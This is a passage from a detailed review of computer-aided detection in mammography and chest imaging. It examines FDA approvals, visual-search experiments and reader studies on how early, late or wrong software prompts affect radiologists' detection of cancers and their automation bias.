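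Obuchowski and colleagues found that readers were about as accurate just before they saw the prompts as in a separate unaided session. This supports using the first pass as the control in a reader study, which saves readers a second session. That design can't be used to test concurrent software, which has no unaided first pass.

### The first concurrent mammography CAD

In March 2017, the FDA approved iCAD's PowerLook Tomo Detection for concurrent use. The software works on breast tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that produces a stack of thin image slices. Reading the stack takes longer than reading a flat image, and the software was meant to save time. It picks out up to five suspicious areas in each stack and blends them into a flat summary image, from which the radiologist can jump to the relevant slices. According to the FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2017),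 no other concurrent CAD for mammography or tomosynthesis existed at the time.

In a cross-over study, twenty radiologists read 240 examinations with and without the software. Cancer was present in 61. Many of the others were also difficult, because 57 showed a harmless abnormality that had led to a biopsy and 20 came from women a radiologist had recalled unnecessarily.

The study measured accuracy as the area under the curve (AUC) that plots a reader's sensitivity at each false-alarm rate. This area is roughly the chance that the reader gives a higher suspicion score to a random examination with cancer than to a random one without. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In this study, radiologists got credit for a cancer only if they also marked its location.

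| Measure | Without software | With software |
|---|---:|---:|
| AUC | 0.841 | 0.850 |
| Sensitivity, all 61 cancer cases | 84.7% | 87.1% |
| Sensitivity, 48 cases with a mass or other soft-tissue sign | 83.7% | 87.1% |
| Sensitivity, 13 cases with calcifications only | 88.1% | 87.3% |
| Specificity | 52.7% | 50.9% |

Reading time fell by 29.2%, or about 20 seconds per examination. The company had to show that reading was faster and that accuracy was "non-inferior", meaning that AUC fell by no more than 0.05, a margin fixed in advance. This required the whole 95% confidence interval for the change in AUC to lie above −0.05, and it ran from −0.012 to 0.030.

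The margin was wide enough that, with equally precise results, software that lowered the AUC from 0.841 to 0.82 would also have passed. The actual result was much better than that and makes a loss of more than 0.012 unlikely. But the confidence interval for the change in AUC includes zero, so the study did not show that the software made radiologists more accurate. The company also tried, and failed, to show that radiologists found more of the cancerous lesions with the software.

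The results for calcifications, specks of calcium that can be a sign of cancer, are the most relevant to unmarked targets because PowerLook does not detect calcifications at all. Early prompts for masses could have drawn radiologists' attention away from them. Sensitivity for the 13 cancers that showed only calcifications fell by only 0.8 percentage points, or about two detections in 260 readings, but 13 cases are too few to rule out a substantial loss. Radiologists can also know in advance that the software does not detect calcifications and look for them on their own. They get no such warning when the software misses a mass, and in a separate test it missed four of 52 cancerous lesions of the kind it should detect.

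The FDA noted that because the study averaged reading times and accuracy separately, there was "no penalty" for a reading that was fast but wrong. A radiologist who hurried past a tumour improved the average time, and a correct answer elsewhere could offset the miss in the average accuracy. The radiologists also knew that the researchers were timing them and that the software was supposed to make them faster. Linking each reading's time to its result could have shown whether the quickest readings produced more misses.

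FDA reviewers had other objections, including the company's removal of 50 examinations because its expert disagreed with the hospital that supplied them. They wrote that the study's limitations would have prevented approval if the company had not addressed them with further analyses, which supported the original conclusions.

The FDA recognised that radiologists might rely too heavily on the absence of a finding and fail to examine the slices properly. In its summary, it treated this risk as reduced because the radiologist always makes the final decision. This is a reasonable safeguard against false prompts, which the radiologist can inspect and reject, but a poor one against unmarked cancers, because a radiologist cannot make a considered decision about an area they never looked at.

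The PowerLook study compared concurrent reading with unaided reading but not with second reading, so it cannot show whether presenting the same findings later would have led to more or fewer misses. The approval did change what a company had to prove about timing. The case for the ImageChecker had been that radiologists would find more cancers if they did extra work at the end, while for PowerLook it was enough that they worked faster without becoming much less accurate.

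### Labels and device classes since 2020

In 2020, the FDA moved CAD for mammograms, breast ultrasound, lung X-rays and dental X-rays into its middle risk class. The rule, which Innolitics reproduces, requires companies to describe the intended reading protocol on the label but does not prescribe when in the reading the CAD output should appear, so both second-reader and concurrent products have continued to appear.

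VisiRad XR, a recent second-reader product, marks possible nodules and masses on chest X-rays. The FDA (2023) cleared it as an aid "only after the physician has performed an initial interpretation". In a sequential study, 24 radiologists read a total of 600 images, first without the marks and then with them. Average sensitivity rose by 7.6 percentage points and specificity fell by 8.6, as expected when late prompts mostly add positive calls. If 50 of 1,000 chest X-rays showed a nodule, changes of that size would mean about four more correct positive calls and 82 more false alarms. The AUC still rose by 0.027 because it measures how well readers rank images by suspicion, not how many false alarms they accept.

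MammoScreen 4, a mammography product that the FDA cleared in July 2025, is for concurrent reading. It marks findings and scores each one from one to ten, and it also scores each breast and the whole examination. The FDA's clearance, which Innolitics reproduces, cites three reader studies in which radiologists had a higher AUC with the software than without it, a stronger result than PowerLook's. The software's output can also feed into a preliminary report, so a radiologist may begin with a draft as well as marks on an image.

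Even a concurrent product may not show every prompt at first. According to Innolitics, the original MammoScreen (2020) showed marks with a score of five or more by default and lower-scoring ones only on request.

The FDA has separate classes for software that only marks findings, software that combines detection and diagnosis, such as MammoScreen 4, and triage software. The agency's guidance on reader studies for CAD does not apply to triage products, even when a company sells CAD and triage software together. A hospital could therefore receive an alert about an urgent scan under one set of rules and prompts within the scan under another. Rule-out software fits neither the class for marking software, which excludes triage and replacing a radiologist's review, nor the triage class, where software can flag cases but must leave every one in the queue.

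### What a label can enforce

A label limits what a company may claim for its software. In the clearance letter for VisiRad XR, the FDA reminds the manufacturer of its duties, such as truthful labelling and reporting adverse events, but the letter gives the agency no means of checking when a particular radiologist looked at the marks. The approvals therefore cannot show whether radiologists kept to the prescribed order; that requires studies of practice.

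A product's design can make the reading order easier or harder to break. The ImageChecker showed its marks only after the radiologist switched them on. Second Look printed its marks on paper, and an operator put the printout in the patient's folder before the radiologist opened it. VisiRad XR places its marked copy behind the original X-ray, so the physician sees the unmarked image first. None of these designs forces the radiologist to finish searching before looking at the prompts, as a compulsory record of the first judgment would.

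Concurrent labels avoid the problem by letting readers view the image and the marks in almost any order. A concurrent reader study therefore measures the software's average effect given its readers' habits, and a hospital whose radiologists look at the marks first may get a different result from the same software.

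## Visual search experiments: what early and late prompts do to the search

Approval studies record what readers decide, but not how they search. In a laboratory, researchers can control when each prompt appears, know where every target is and track the viewer's eye movements. Many laboratory experiments measure coverage, the share of the image that lies close to at least one fixation (a point where the eyes come to rest). Most participants are volunteers without medical training, who can give far more hours than radiologists can.

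### Prompts from the start

In *When and Why Might a Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) System Interfere with Visual Search?*, Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012) had 47 untrained observers look for a letter T among Ls in a noisy image. Some searched with simulated CAD, which marked 75% of the targets and 10% of the distractors from the start.

In the first experiment, the marks showed where a target might be. Observers did better overall with them, but missed more of the unmarked targets than they did without CAD. In the second, the marks helped observers identify an item rather than locate it. They didn't improve overall performance, and observers did not do significantly worse on unmarked targets. Yet observers with CAD looked at less of the image in both experiments, so lower coverage doesn't always mean more misses. If observers had simply given up early, their search times should have been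 clearly shorter, but they were not.

A later online experiment with 163 people did find early quitting, but only when the marks were reliable. Each image contained 12 letters, and a third of the images included a target. For one group, a red circle surrounded the target in 75% of the images that had one. This group found 78% of all targets, compared with 63% for a group without circles. But it missed more targets than the group without circles when the circle surrounded the wrong letter, and it answered "absent" faster when there was no target. A third group, whose circles were right only 25% of the time, showed neither effect.

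Both groups that saw circles received the same instructions, so they must have learned from experience how far to trust the circles. This supports Strigini and colleagues' concern that readers may search less as software improves.

### When targets are rare

People miss targets more often when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms* (2017), Kunar, Watson and colleagues review several explanations. One is that people who have answered "absent" hundreds of times sometimes press the same key by mistake. Letting them correct their last answer reduces the effect but does not remove it. Making them wait before they answer doesn't remove it either.

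The psychologists Wolfe and Van Wert attribute the effect to two other changes. People stop searching each image sooner, which is usually harmless when nearly every image is empty. Eye tracking supports this explanation, because in most misses of rare targets, people ended the search before their eyes landed on the target. People also require stronger evidence before they report a target, which can increase misses even if they search just as thoroughly.

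There is some evidence of the same effect in experts. Researchers slipped 50 mammograms with known cancers into the normal work of a breast screening service over several months. According to Kunar, the readers missed 30% of them, a higher rate than when cancers were common. Kunar and colleagues cite a similar result for specialists who examine cervical cells, but also a study of chest images in which changing the prevalence had little effect on radiologists' AUC. A reader who becomes more cautious about reporting can miss more targets while the AUC stays the same, so the chest study is better evidence against worse discrimination than against a higher threshold for reporting.

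Kunar and colleagues then tested prompts on rare targets. Untrained participants searched real mammograms with masses pasted in. When they searched for one kind of cancer, correct prompts reduced misses, but they missed a large proportion of the cancers when the prompts were wrong. In further experiments, they searched for a range of masses, some cancerous and some benign. Correct prompts again reduced misses, whereas wrong or absent prompts increased both misses and false alarms. Participants were also more likely to misidentify a mass that lay outside the prompt.

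The prevalence effect disappeared when people searched for this wider range of masses with prompts. In Kunar's later experiments, correct prompts made people more willing to report a target. This may explain the result, since it would offset the caution people show when targets are rare.

Wrong prompts may do more damage when targets are rare. Drew, Guthrie and Reback (2020), in *Worse in real life*, tracked people's eyes as they searched for a T among Ls. As Kunar describes the results, an incorrect prompt shown from the start caused a greater loss when 10% of images contained a target than when targets were common. The loss was smaller when people had to click on an area to see the software's output for it. However, the researchers compared each system with unaided search, not directly with the other system.

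### Prompts after a first search

In *Is there a safety-net effect with computer-aided detection (CAD)?*, Du-Crow, Warren and colleagues (2019) tested whether people search less carefully when they expect prompts. They asked 52 non-experts to look for clusters of tiny bright specks in synthetic breast images. Each person searched 100 images with CAD as a second reader and without it, and the researchers tracked 48 participants' eye movements.

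People covered significantly less of the image when they expected prompts, even though no bright marks were on the screen yet to attract their eyes. They found many more of the marked targets with CAD than they did without it. CAD made no significant difference to how many unmarked targets they found (p = 0.382).

That p-value means that if CAD had no effect on unmarked targets, chance would produce a difference at least as large in about 38% of such experiments. It does not rule out a loss. The test statistic corresponds to an average difference of about 0.12 standard deviations of the effect's variation between people, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.15 to 0.4. A loss of more than about 0.4 standard deviations is therefore unlikely, whichever condition did slightly better. If that standard deviation were 15 percentage points, for example, the average person could still have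 lost six points of sensitivity.

By the same measure, the drop in coverage was about 0.8 standard deviations and the gain on marked targets about 1.6. Second reading therefore probably did not harm the detection of unmarked targets nearly as much as it helped with marked ones. A modest loss is still possible and could matter in screening. The experiment also does not show that the weaker first search was harmless, because people looked at each image a second time and may have found some targets they had missed.

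Kunar compared early and late prompts in 20 volunteers. In the early condition, any prompt appeared with the mammogram. In the late condition, volunteers answered first, always saw the software's result and then answered again. They judged 1,000 mammograms in each condition, 100 of them with a cancer pasted in. A prompt marked the cancer on 60 of these, marked the wrong place on 20 and was absent from the other 20. Prompts also appeared on a quarter of the normal mammograms.

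People missed 21% of the cancers with late prompts and 29% with early ones, with no significant difference in false alarms. The advantage of late prompts came from cancers where the prompt marked the wrong place. When there was no prompt, the difference was not significant. When the prompt was correct, people missed more cancers with late prompts (11%) than with early ones (6%). Kunar suggests that once people had answered "absent", they were more inclined to stick to that answer and dismiss a correct prompt.

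The best order in this experiment therefore depends on how often the software is right. With early prompts, people found five more of every 100 cancers the software marked correctly, but missed many more of those it did not mark correctly. If people had kept the same miss rates with better software, early prompts would have led to fewer missed cancers overall once the software correctly marked somewhere between 74% and 85% of cancers. This threshold is a range because it is unclear whether the published averages weight the three kinds of prompt equally. People might also search less carefully with better software, which would raise the threshold.

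It is also unclear what people had actually seen, because they answered only "present" or "absent" and did not point to the cancer. A wrong prompt could make someone answer "present" without noticing the cancer elsewhere, and this would be counted as a hit. Kunar thinks something like this happened, because people spent an average of only 0.5 seconds on the second look, compared with 1.3 seconds on the first. They may also have found the cancer before a wrong prompt could distract them. Asking people to point to the cancer would have distinguished between these explanations.

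Kunar argues that her results count against Du-Crow and colleagues' worry that people will treat late prompts as a safety net and search less thoroughly. But she compared late prompts with early prompts, not with unaided reading. People who expect a late prompt could search less thoroughly and still do better than people distracted by a wrong prompt from the start. The first-pass data that Obuchowski and colleagues collected from radiologists are better evidence, and they showed no loss of accuracy.

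It is also unclear whether second reading beats unaided judgment when targets are rare. Veeva's *Project 3 Example Human AI Collaboration Tester HAICT Exp7*, a trial record, summarises earlier experiments in which people judged which colour was most common in a group of shapes. Compared with unaided judgment, advice from a second reader improved performance when half the cases were "bad" but significantly worsened it when only a tenth were. People had no hidden target to find, so the loss must have come from how they made or revised their decisions, and a thorough first search may not prevent that kind of error.

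### When people choose whether to see prompts

Kunar also let people decide, after giving a first answer, whether to see the software's result. They chose to see it on only 34% of images. They missed more cancers than with automatic early prompts (32% against 26%) but raised fewer false alarms (17% against 30%). Fewer false alarms would be expected if people rarely saw the false prompts.

The volunteers did not ask for the software's result significantly more often when there was a cancer. They looked at it on 39.9% of images with a cancer and 34.5% of images without. Prompts on demand work best if people know when they are likely to be wrong, and these volunteers had little idea. In another laboratory study, interactive prompts changed neither sensitivity nor specificity compared with no CAD.

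The radiologists in Hupse and colleagues' study did benefit from prompts on demand. Their expertise may have helped them decide where to ask for one, and cancers were common in the set they read. Kunar's volunteers were also in a hurry. In the experiment with optional prompts, she discarded about one in seven responses, mostly because people answered implausibly fast.

### Is a bright mark the problem?

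Kunar argues for late prompts partly because bright marks attract attention. In related work, marks still influenced people who had been told to ignore them. If that were the only problem, a message beside the image should be safer than a box on top of it.

Four experiments with 152 participants replaced the box with a message such as "Cancer Present" or "Cancer Likely". People still missed more cancers when the message did not indicate cancer. The experiments had no condition without software, so some of that gap may show that correct messages helped. But people also missed more cancers when the software displayed a message on every mammogram, including all-clears, than when it displayed only warnings. This suggests that trust in the software's judgment is a second source of error, which delaying the message would not remove.

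### Simulated masses read in both orders

One experiment compared unaided reading, second reading and concurrent reading. The researchers added simulated masses at random places in 100 normal mammograms to make one set with faint masses and another with clearer ones. Seven readers examined both sets in all three ways, marking each suspected mass and scoring how probable it was.

The software alone found 73.5% of the faint masses, with about 1.5 false prompts per image, and 70.7% of the clearer ones, with about 1.3. The table gives the percentage of masses that readers found, followed by their false marks per image. "Confident" findings are those readers scored at 50 or more.

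| Findings counted | No prompts | Second reading | Concurrent reading |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Faint masses, confident | 42.2% (0.43) | 54.0% (0.56) | 59.4% (0.50) |
| Faint masses, all | 57.3% (1.07) | 71.0% (1.48) | 70.3% (1.21) |
| Clearer masses, confident | 75.3% (0.16) | 78.9% (0.22) | 79.7% (0.26) |
| Clearer masses, all | 85.2% (0.49) | 88.7% (0.70) | 86.4% (0.64) |

Prompts helped much more with the faint masses, which the software was far better at finding than the readers were. The order made less difference, and the two orders did not differ significantly for either set on a measure that combined detections and false marks across thresholds.

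The timing of the prompts may have affected how confidently readers marked faint masses. The share of these masses that readers detected confidently was about five percentage points higher with concurrent reading than with second reading (95% confidence interval 1 to 10). This advantage disappears when low-scoring findings also count, so readers seem to have marked about as many faint masses with late prompts but given more of them low scores. This fits Kunar's finding that people are more likely to dismiss a correct prompt if they have already judged the image. In a clinic, a low-confidence finding may not lead to a recall.

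These averages combine the masses that the software marked with those it missed, which were more than a quarter of the total. Masses were also far more common than cancers are in screening, and they were placed at random, so knowing where cancers usually occur was less useful to readers. The experiment is therefore good evidence that neither order is always far better overall, but weak evidence about how concurrent prompts affect unmarked targets in screening.

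### Does lower coverage mean a worse search?

Lower coverage could mean that prompts helped the radiologist skip unimportant tissue, or that the radiologist stopped looking for anything the software missed.

Eye tracking of radiologists shows the first effect more clearly when researchers average over all cases. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, 2025), 12 screening radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer, with and without AI. With AI, their fixations covered 9.5% of the breast instead of 11.1%, and they looked at the area of the cancer for 5.4 seconds instead of 4.4. AUC rose from 0.93 to 0.97, and reading time did not change significantly.

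Radiologists did not look at the cancer any sooner with AI. They first fixated on it after 3.8 seconds with AI and 3.4 seconds without, which was not a significant difference. The benefit therefore seems to have come more from examining the right area for longer or judging it better than from finding it. If so, a prompt shown after the first search might provide much of the same help, though the study did not test this. In many cases, the radiologist would already have looked at the right place.

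The trade publication Diagnostic Imaging (2025) quotes the researchers as saying that radiologists examined the images "less comprehensively" with AI. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* describes a radiologist who covered 12.3% of a healthy woman's breast without AI and 9.2% with it, and correctly chose not to recall her either time. The same reduction could be dangerous for a woman with a tumour that the AI did not mark.

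Prompts can increase coverage, as early boxes did on correctly marked images in the chest X-ray study by Matsumoto and colleagues. But the study included 12 images with a nodule and no box. On these, one of the three radiologists found eight nodules without the software and only two with it. The other two did slightly better with the software, going from seven to eight and from five to seven. The first radiologist was also the fastest and covered the least of the lungs on correctly marked images, though still more with boxes than without. Twelve images are too few to estimate the size of the effect, but the results show how an average over readers can hide a large loss for one of them.

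Early prompts can also make searches of colon CT scans longer. AuntMinnieEurope's *CTC CAD boosts readers' attention* reports a British eye-tracking study in which CAD drew radiologists' attention to polyps sooner but increased the time they spent on the scans.

To study what happens when the software is wrong, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tracked the eye movements of ten British screening readers on 60 mammograms, first without AI and then with it six weeks later. On cancers that the AI missed, the readers made 0.47 fixations per second without AI and 0.44 with it, and their median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. The researchers attribute the undetected cancers to "reduced search effort and fewer pauses" (quoted by Hall, 2026, in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*). They found no change in fixation behaviour when the AI was correct.

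The fixation rate fell by only about 6%, which seems small compared with such a large loss of sensitivity. Readers may have looked at some of the cancers and then dismissed them because the AI had not marked them. The fixation rate also does not measure how much of the breast a reader covered. Every reader worked without AI first, so changes between the sessions unrelated to the AI could have contributed to the difference.

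False prompts can also take up time that a reader could use to search. In the same study, median reading time was 25 seconds for mammograms with no prompts and 34 seconds for those with four or more, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Some of that difference may arise because mammograms with many prompts are harder to read.

The Gommers, Matsumoto and Taib studies all compared reading with and without software, and none compared early with late prompts. RSNA (2025), the society that publishes the journal *Radiology*, reported that Gommers's team was running further reader studies to compare AI information shown as soon as a case opens with information shown only on request.

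## Mammography reader studies: right, wrong and missing prompts

Most participants in the laboratory searches had no medical training, and experience might protect professional readers from the same errors. Several mammography studies can test this, because the researchers knew which cancers the software had marked and could separately count how many unmarked cancers readers missed.

### Better and worse prompts

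In *Soft-Copy Mammographic Readings with Different Computer-assisted Detection Cuing Environments* (Zheng, Ganott and colleagues, 2001), seven radiologists read mammograms in five display modes. One mode had no prompts, and the other four showed prompts on the image, so this was concurrent reading. In those four modes, the software marked either 90% or 50% of the abnormalities and added either 0.5 or 2 false prompts per image. The radiologists missed more abnormalities in unprompted areas when the prompts were less accurate.

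In *Detecting abnormalities in noncued areas of digitized mammograms*, Poller, Zheng and colleagues (2002) had a single radiologist ignore every marked region and report only abnormalities elsewhere. The radiologist found 76% of abnormalities with no prompts on the screen, but only 43% to 60% of the unmarked ones with prompts, depending on the mode. Part of this gap may arise because software tends to leave the harder abnormalities unmarked. But the radiologist also found fewer unmarked abnormalities when false prompts rose from 0.5 to 2 per image, although the abnormalities themselves should have been no harder. False prompts apparently did harm even though the radiologist was trying to ignore them.

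These figures suggest how good the software must be before early prompts are worth having. Suppose a reader finds 76% of all abnormalities unaided but, with prompts, only 43% of those the software leaves unmarked, the worst result in the study. If the software marks 90% of abnormalities, the extra misses among unmarked ones lower overall sensitivity by 3.3 percentage points, while finding every marked one would add 21.6. If it marks only half, the loss is 16.5 points and the greatest possible gain is 12. Poller and colleagues also warn that a poor system could make radiologists worse overall, though one reader is too few to establish where the threshold lies.

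### A trial with no average effect

*An evaluation of the impact of computer-based prompts on screen readers' interpretation of mammograms* (Taylor, Champness and colleagues, 2004) reports a British trial of the ImageChecker, a mammography CAD system. British screening uses double reading, and the researchers wanted to know whether less qualified staff with CAD could replace a radiologist as the second reader. The 50 readers were 30 radiologists, 15 radiographers and five breast clinicians. They read 180 cases, 60 of them with cancer, once with prompts and once without, at least a week apart and in random order. Twenty of the cancers were interval cancers that a panel of radiologists later judged visible on the original mammogram.

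The readers viewed the films on a light box and had a paper copy of each mammogram beside them, which showed the prompts in the sessions with CAD. The researchers told them to look at the films in the normal way before looking at the prompts, which is second reading, but did not enforce this. Readers were also told to pay particular attention to the marked areas, and they could have looked at the printout first at any time. Doing so would have made the reading concurrent, and the two kinds of reading cannot be separated in the results.

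CAD had no significant effect on average sensitivity or specificity. The reanalysis by Alberdi and colleagues breaks down readers' rates of misses and false alarms by what the software had marked.

| Mammograms | Errors without prompts | Errors with prompts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cancer, correctly marked | 14.0% | 12.4% |
| Cancer, not marked | 57.1% | 59.4% |
| No cancer, no prompts | 15.5% | 9.7% |
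| No cancer, false prompts | 18.9% | 20.0% |

If readers had accepted every correct mark without losing any other finding, sensitivity would have risen by 10.5 percentage points. Readers made 35 fewer errors on marked cancers but 18 more on unmarked ones, and sensitivity rose by about half a point.

Readers often change their minds between sessions, so shifts this small could be chance. To test this, Alberdi and colleagues counted how often a reader judged a cancer correctly in one session and wrongly in the other. When the software had marked the cancer, 147 decisions were better with prompts and 113 were worse. When it had not marked the cancer, 73 were better and 89 were worse. A difference this large between the two patterns would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.027), but the test treats all 422 changes as independent, and many came from the same readers and cancers.

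The only significant change in the table is that false alarms fell on normal mammograms without prompts. The absence of prompts seems to have reassured readers, which spared some healthy women a recall but is risky when the software has missed a cancer.

The trial also found that readers and the software tended to miss the same cancers. Unaided readers missed 24.7% and the software missed 25%. Both missed the cancer in 14.3% of readings, compared with about 6.2% if their misses had been independent. The odds that an unaided reader would miss a cancer were about eight times as high if the software had missed it too. For false alarms, the corresponding ratio was only 1.3. The software marked 36 of the 40 cancers that routine screening had detected, but only nine of the 20 interval cancers, for which readers most needed help.

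### Which readers gained and which lost

Povyakalo and colleagues used the same data to examine whether CAD helped some readers and harmed others. They measured each cancer's difficulty by the share of readers who missed it unaided. They measured each reader's skill by unaided sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is zero for guessing and one for perfect reading. They estimated the chance that a reader of a given skill would recall a cancer of a given difficulty, with and without prompts.

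With prompts, the 44 weaker readers found 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8), but the six best readers found 14.5 points fewer of the 15 difficult ones (3.4 to 25.7). Those six had found 40% of the difficult cancers without prompts, so they lost about a third of their detections and fell slightly below the weaker readers' unprompted rate of 29%.

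The loss amounts to about 13 detections, and Povyakalo and colleagues chose the cutoffs between groups after seeing the results. The six readers were also classed as the best because they did well in the unaided sessions. Some of that was probably luck, so their results might have fallen in another session even without prompts. Povyakalo and colleagues doubt that this explains the finding, because readers' overall scores were not significantly related to their sensitivity. Taylor's team had found no evidence that CAD affected able and less able readers differently. The result is best treated as a hypothesis, but it is plausible because strong readers have more correct findings on difficult cancers to lose, and the software is least likely to mark those cancers.

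CAD had a much larger average effect in *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* (2003). Nineteen radiologists read 120 earlier mammograms, 31 of them from women who later had an interval cancer. The software marked places for a second review. Sensitivity rose from 32.2% to 42.1%, but the radiologists also recalled a larger share of the women without cancer, 23.9% instead of 16.9%.

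Most of this may reflect a greater willingness to recall. Signal detection theory separates that willingness from a reader's ability to tell cancer from normal tissue, which it measures as d′. The d′ calculated from the average rates was 0.50 without CAD and 0.51 with it, so the radiologists were hardly any better at telling the two apart. All 19 recalled more women when they used CAD. In the British trial the overall false-alarm rate hardly changed, which may be one reason sensitivity did not rise there.

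### When the software misses most cancers

The British trial included few cancers that the software had missed, so *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) used a harder set of 60 cases, 30 of them with cancer. The software had marked 10 of the cancers correctly, put prompts only in the wrong place on 11, and put no prompts on 9. Twenty readers from the trial read the set with prompts. Nobody told them that the software would do much worse than before.

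The readers who had prompts had a sensitivity of only 52%. To find out whether the cancers were simply hard to see, the researchers had 19 other readers examine the same films without prompts. This group's sensitivity was 68%.

Six experienced members of the second group later looked at the cancers again, this time knowing where they were. Their answers suggested that six of the cancers were probably invisible on the mammogram. The table shows the percentage of women with cancer whom readers recalled, before and after the researchers excluded those six cancers.

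| Cancers | With prompts | Without prompts | With prompts, six removed | Without prompts, six removed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All | 52% | 68% | 61% | 73% |
| Correctly marked | 81% | 90% | 81% | 90% |
| Prompts only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% | 55% | 67% |
| No prompts on the mammogram | 21% | 46% | 33% | 54% |

The differences for both kinds of unmarked cancer remained significant after the removal. But the researchers could not assign readers to the groups at random, because they planned the second study only after seeing the results of the first. The group with prompts also did worse on correctly marked cancers, where the software should have helped. That difference was not significant, but it may mean these readers were more reluctant to recall anyone. They also raised slightly fewer false alarms (10% against 14%).

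Subtracting the nine-point gap on correctly marked cancers from the other two gaps gives a rough correction. With the six cancers removed, this leaves a loss of 12 points for mammograms without prompts but only three for those with prompts in the wrong place. Missing prompts may therefore do more harm than misplaced ones. However, the study counted any recall of a woman with cancer as correct, even if the reader recalled her because of a false prompt and never noticed the tumour. This could hide some of the harm from misplaced prompts.

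Some readers did not notice how badly the software was performing. Ten of the 20 readers returned a questionnaire about the set. Four of these thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as in the trial, and five found the prompts more useful than before because fewer were distracting.

The procedure was the same as in the trial, and readers had the marked printout from the start. Alberdi and colleagues wrote in 2005 that they had found no evidence of reduced attention in either study, though neither study tracked readers' eyes. If readers instead noticed cancers and then dismissed them, making them read first without the printout would have helped only if it also stopped them from withdrawing findings.

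### Prompts on request

Prompts on request are meant to help readers who notice a cancer but judge it harmless. *Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support* (Samulski, Hupse and colleagues, 2010) tested them on a workstation that showed the software's outline and suspicion score only for spots the reader clicked.

Four screening radiologists and five other people trained to read mammograms examined 120 cases with and without this system. Forty of the cases contained a cancerous mass that the original screening had missed. Sensitivity, averaged over false-alarm rates up to 10%, rose from 25.1% to 34.8% (p = 0.012), with no significant change in reading time. Most of the improvement came from the non-radiologists, whose sensitivity rose from 25.2% to 39.2%. The radiologists' rose from 24.9% to 29.3%, and one of the four did worse with the system.

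The software had 546 false regions to show, and the average reader never clicked on about half of them. But readers also failed to click on or report about five of its 41 correct regions, so those marks stayed hidden. The share of correct marks that stay hidden could be higher in routine screening, because readers in the study had more reason than usual to examine doubtful spots. They knew roughly how many cases contained cancer and had to mark at least one finding in every case that was not obviously normal.

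Samulski and colleagues also tried combining the reader's and software's scores without showing readers the software's output. For each finding a reader had reported, they averaged the two scores using fixed weights. Sensitivity was 32.9%, not significantly different from that of the interactive system. For the four radiologists it was 32.7%, compared with 29.3% when they weighed the software's score themselves. This method cannot add a cancer that the reader never reported, so it can help only by ranking the reported findings better. It also cannot affect the reader's search, because the software's score is added after the reader has finished.

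### Newer AI and wrong advice

Deep-learning products often offer several kinds of cue at once. In a test with 14 American radiologists and 240 mammograms, the software always displayed a score for the whole examination. It also offered marks and gave a local score for any spot the radiologist clicked. AUC rose from 0.87 to 0.89, but the design could not show which cue, or which moment, was responsible. Radiologists spent 11% less time on examinations with low scores. If the software gives a low score to a mammogram with cancer, that time is taken from a woman who needs a careful reading.

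Better software makes such mistakes less often, but the newer studies suggest that they can still mislead professional readers. Taib and colleagues found that sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% on 14 cancers that modern commercial AI had missed, when readers saw its prompts while interpreting the mammograms. On 14 normal mammograms with false prompts, specificity rose from 21% to 39%, although one would expect it to fall if readers simply obeyed every mark.

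The scores beside the prompts may explain this. AuntMinnie describes a normal mammogram on which the AI placed three prompts, with suspicion scores of 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers marked a false positive on it without AI, but only two did with AI. A low score may reassure a reader much as a missing prompt does. Alternatively, readers may have been more reluctant to recall anyone in the second session, which would have lowered sensitivity and raised specificity whatever the AI displayed.

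Wrong advice had an even larger effect in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023). Before rating each mammogram, 27 radiologists saw a suggested BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a mammogram looks, instead of marks. The suggestions were correct for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them, and wrong for 12 of the next 40. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% and 19.8% correctly.

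These figures don't show how often a deployed system would mislead radiologists. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, points out that the AI was simulated. Every mammogram also came with a suggestion, so the experiment did not measure how many of the 12 mammograms the radiologists would have rated correctly alone. A wrong category is not always serious, either, since two neighbouring categories can lead to the same recall decision.

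AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a 2026 experiment in which Filippo Pesapane and colleagues tested whether radiologists resist wrong AI ratings better if they judge the mammograms first. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, and the researchers secretly changed 30% of the AI's ratings by one category. Radiologists followed the wrong rating in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%) when it appeared before their decision, and abandoned a correct judgment for it in 61 of 180 (33.9%) when it appeared afterwards.

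The difference is only four readings. Even if all the readings were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 8 percentage points in favour of early advice to 12 in favour of late advice. The two rates also measure slightly different things. A radiologist who agrees with a wrong rating shown first might have made the same mistake alone, whereas one who gives up a correct first judgment does so after seeing the AI's rating. The experiment therefore gives little support to the idea that an initial judgment protects radiologists from bad advice, although AuntMinnieEurope reports that a safer workflow may require one.

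The rates were much lower in both orders, 17.8% and 17.2%, when radiologists saw heatmaps showing which parts of the image had influenced the AI. But the heatmaps always came in the last of three sessions, so familiarity with the mammograms may account for part of the improvement.

Advice given after a first reading can change a judgment for good or bad reasons. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), trainee radiologists explained why they had revised their assessments after seeing AI output. When they changed the category, some said the AI had shown them something they had overlooked, while others said they trusted it more than their first judgment. When only their confidence changed, trust in the AI was the main reason. Reading the image first still lets radiologists use the AI to correct oversights, but it doesn't prevent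 them from deferring to the software without looking again.

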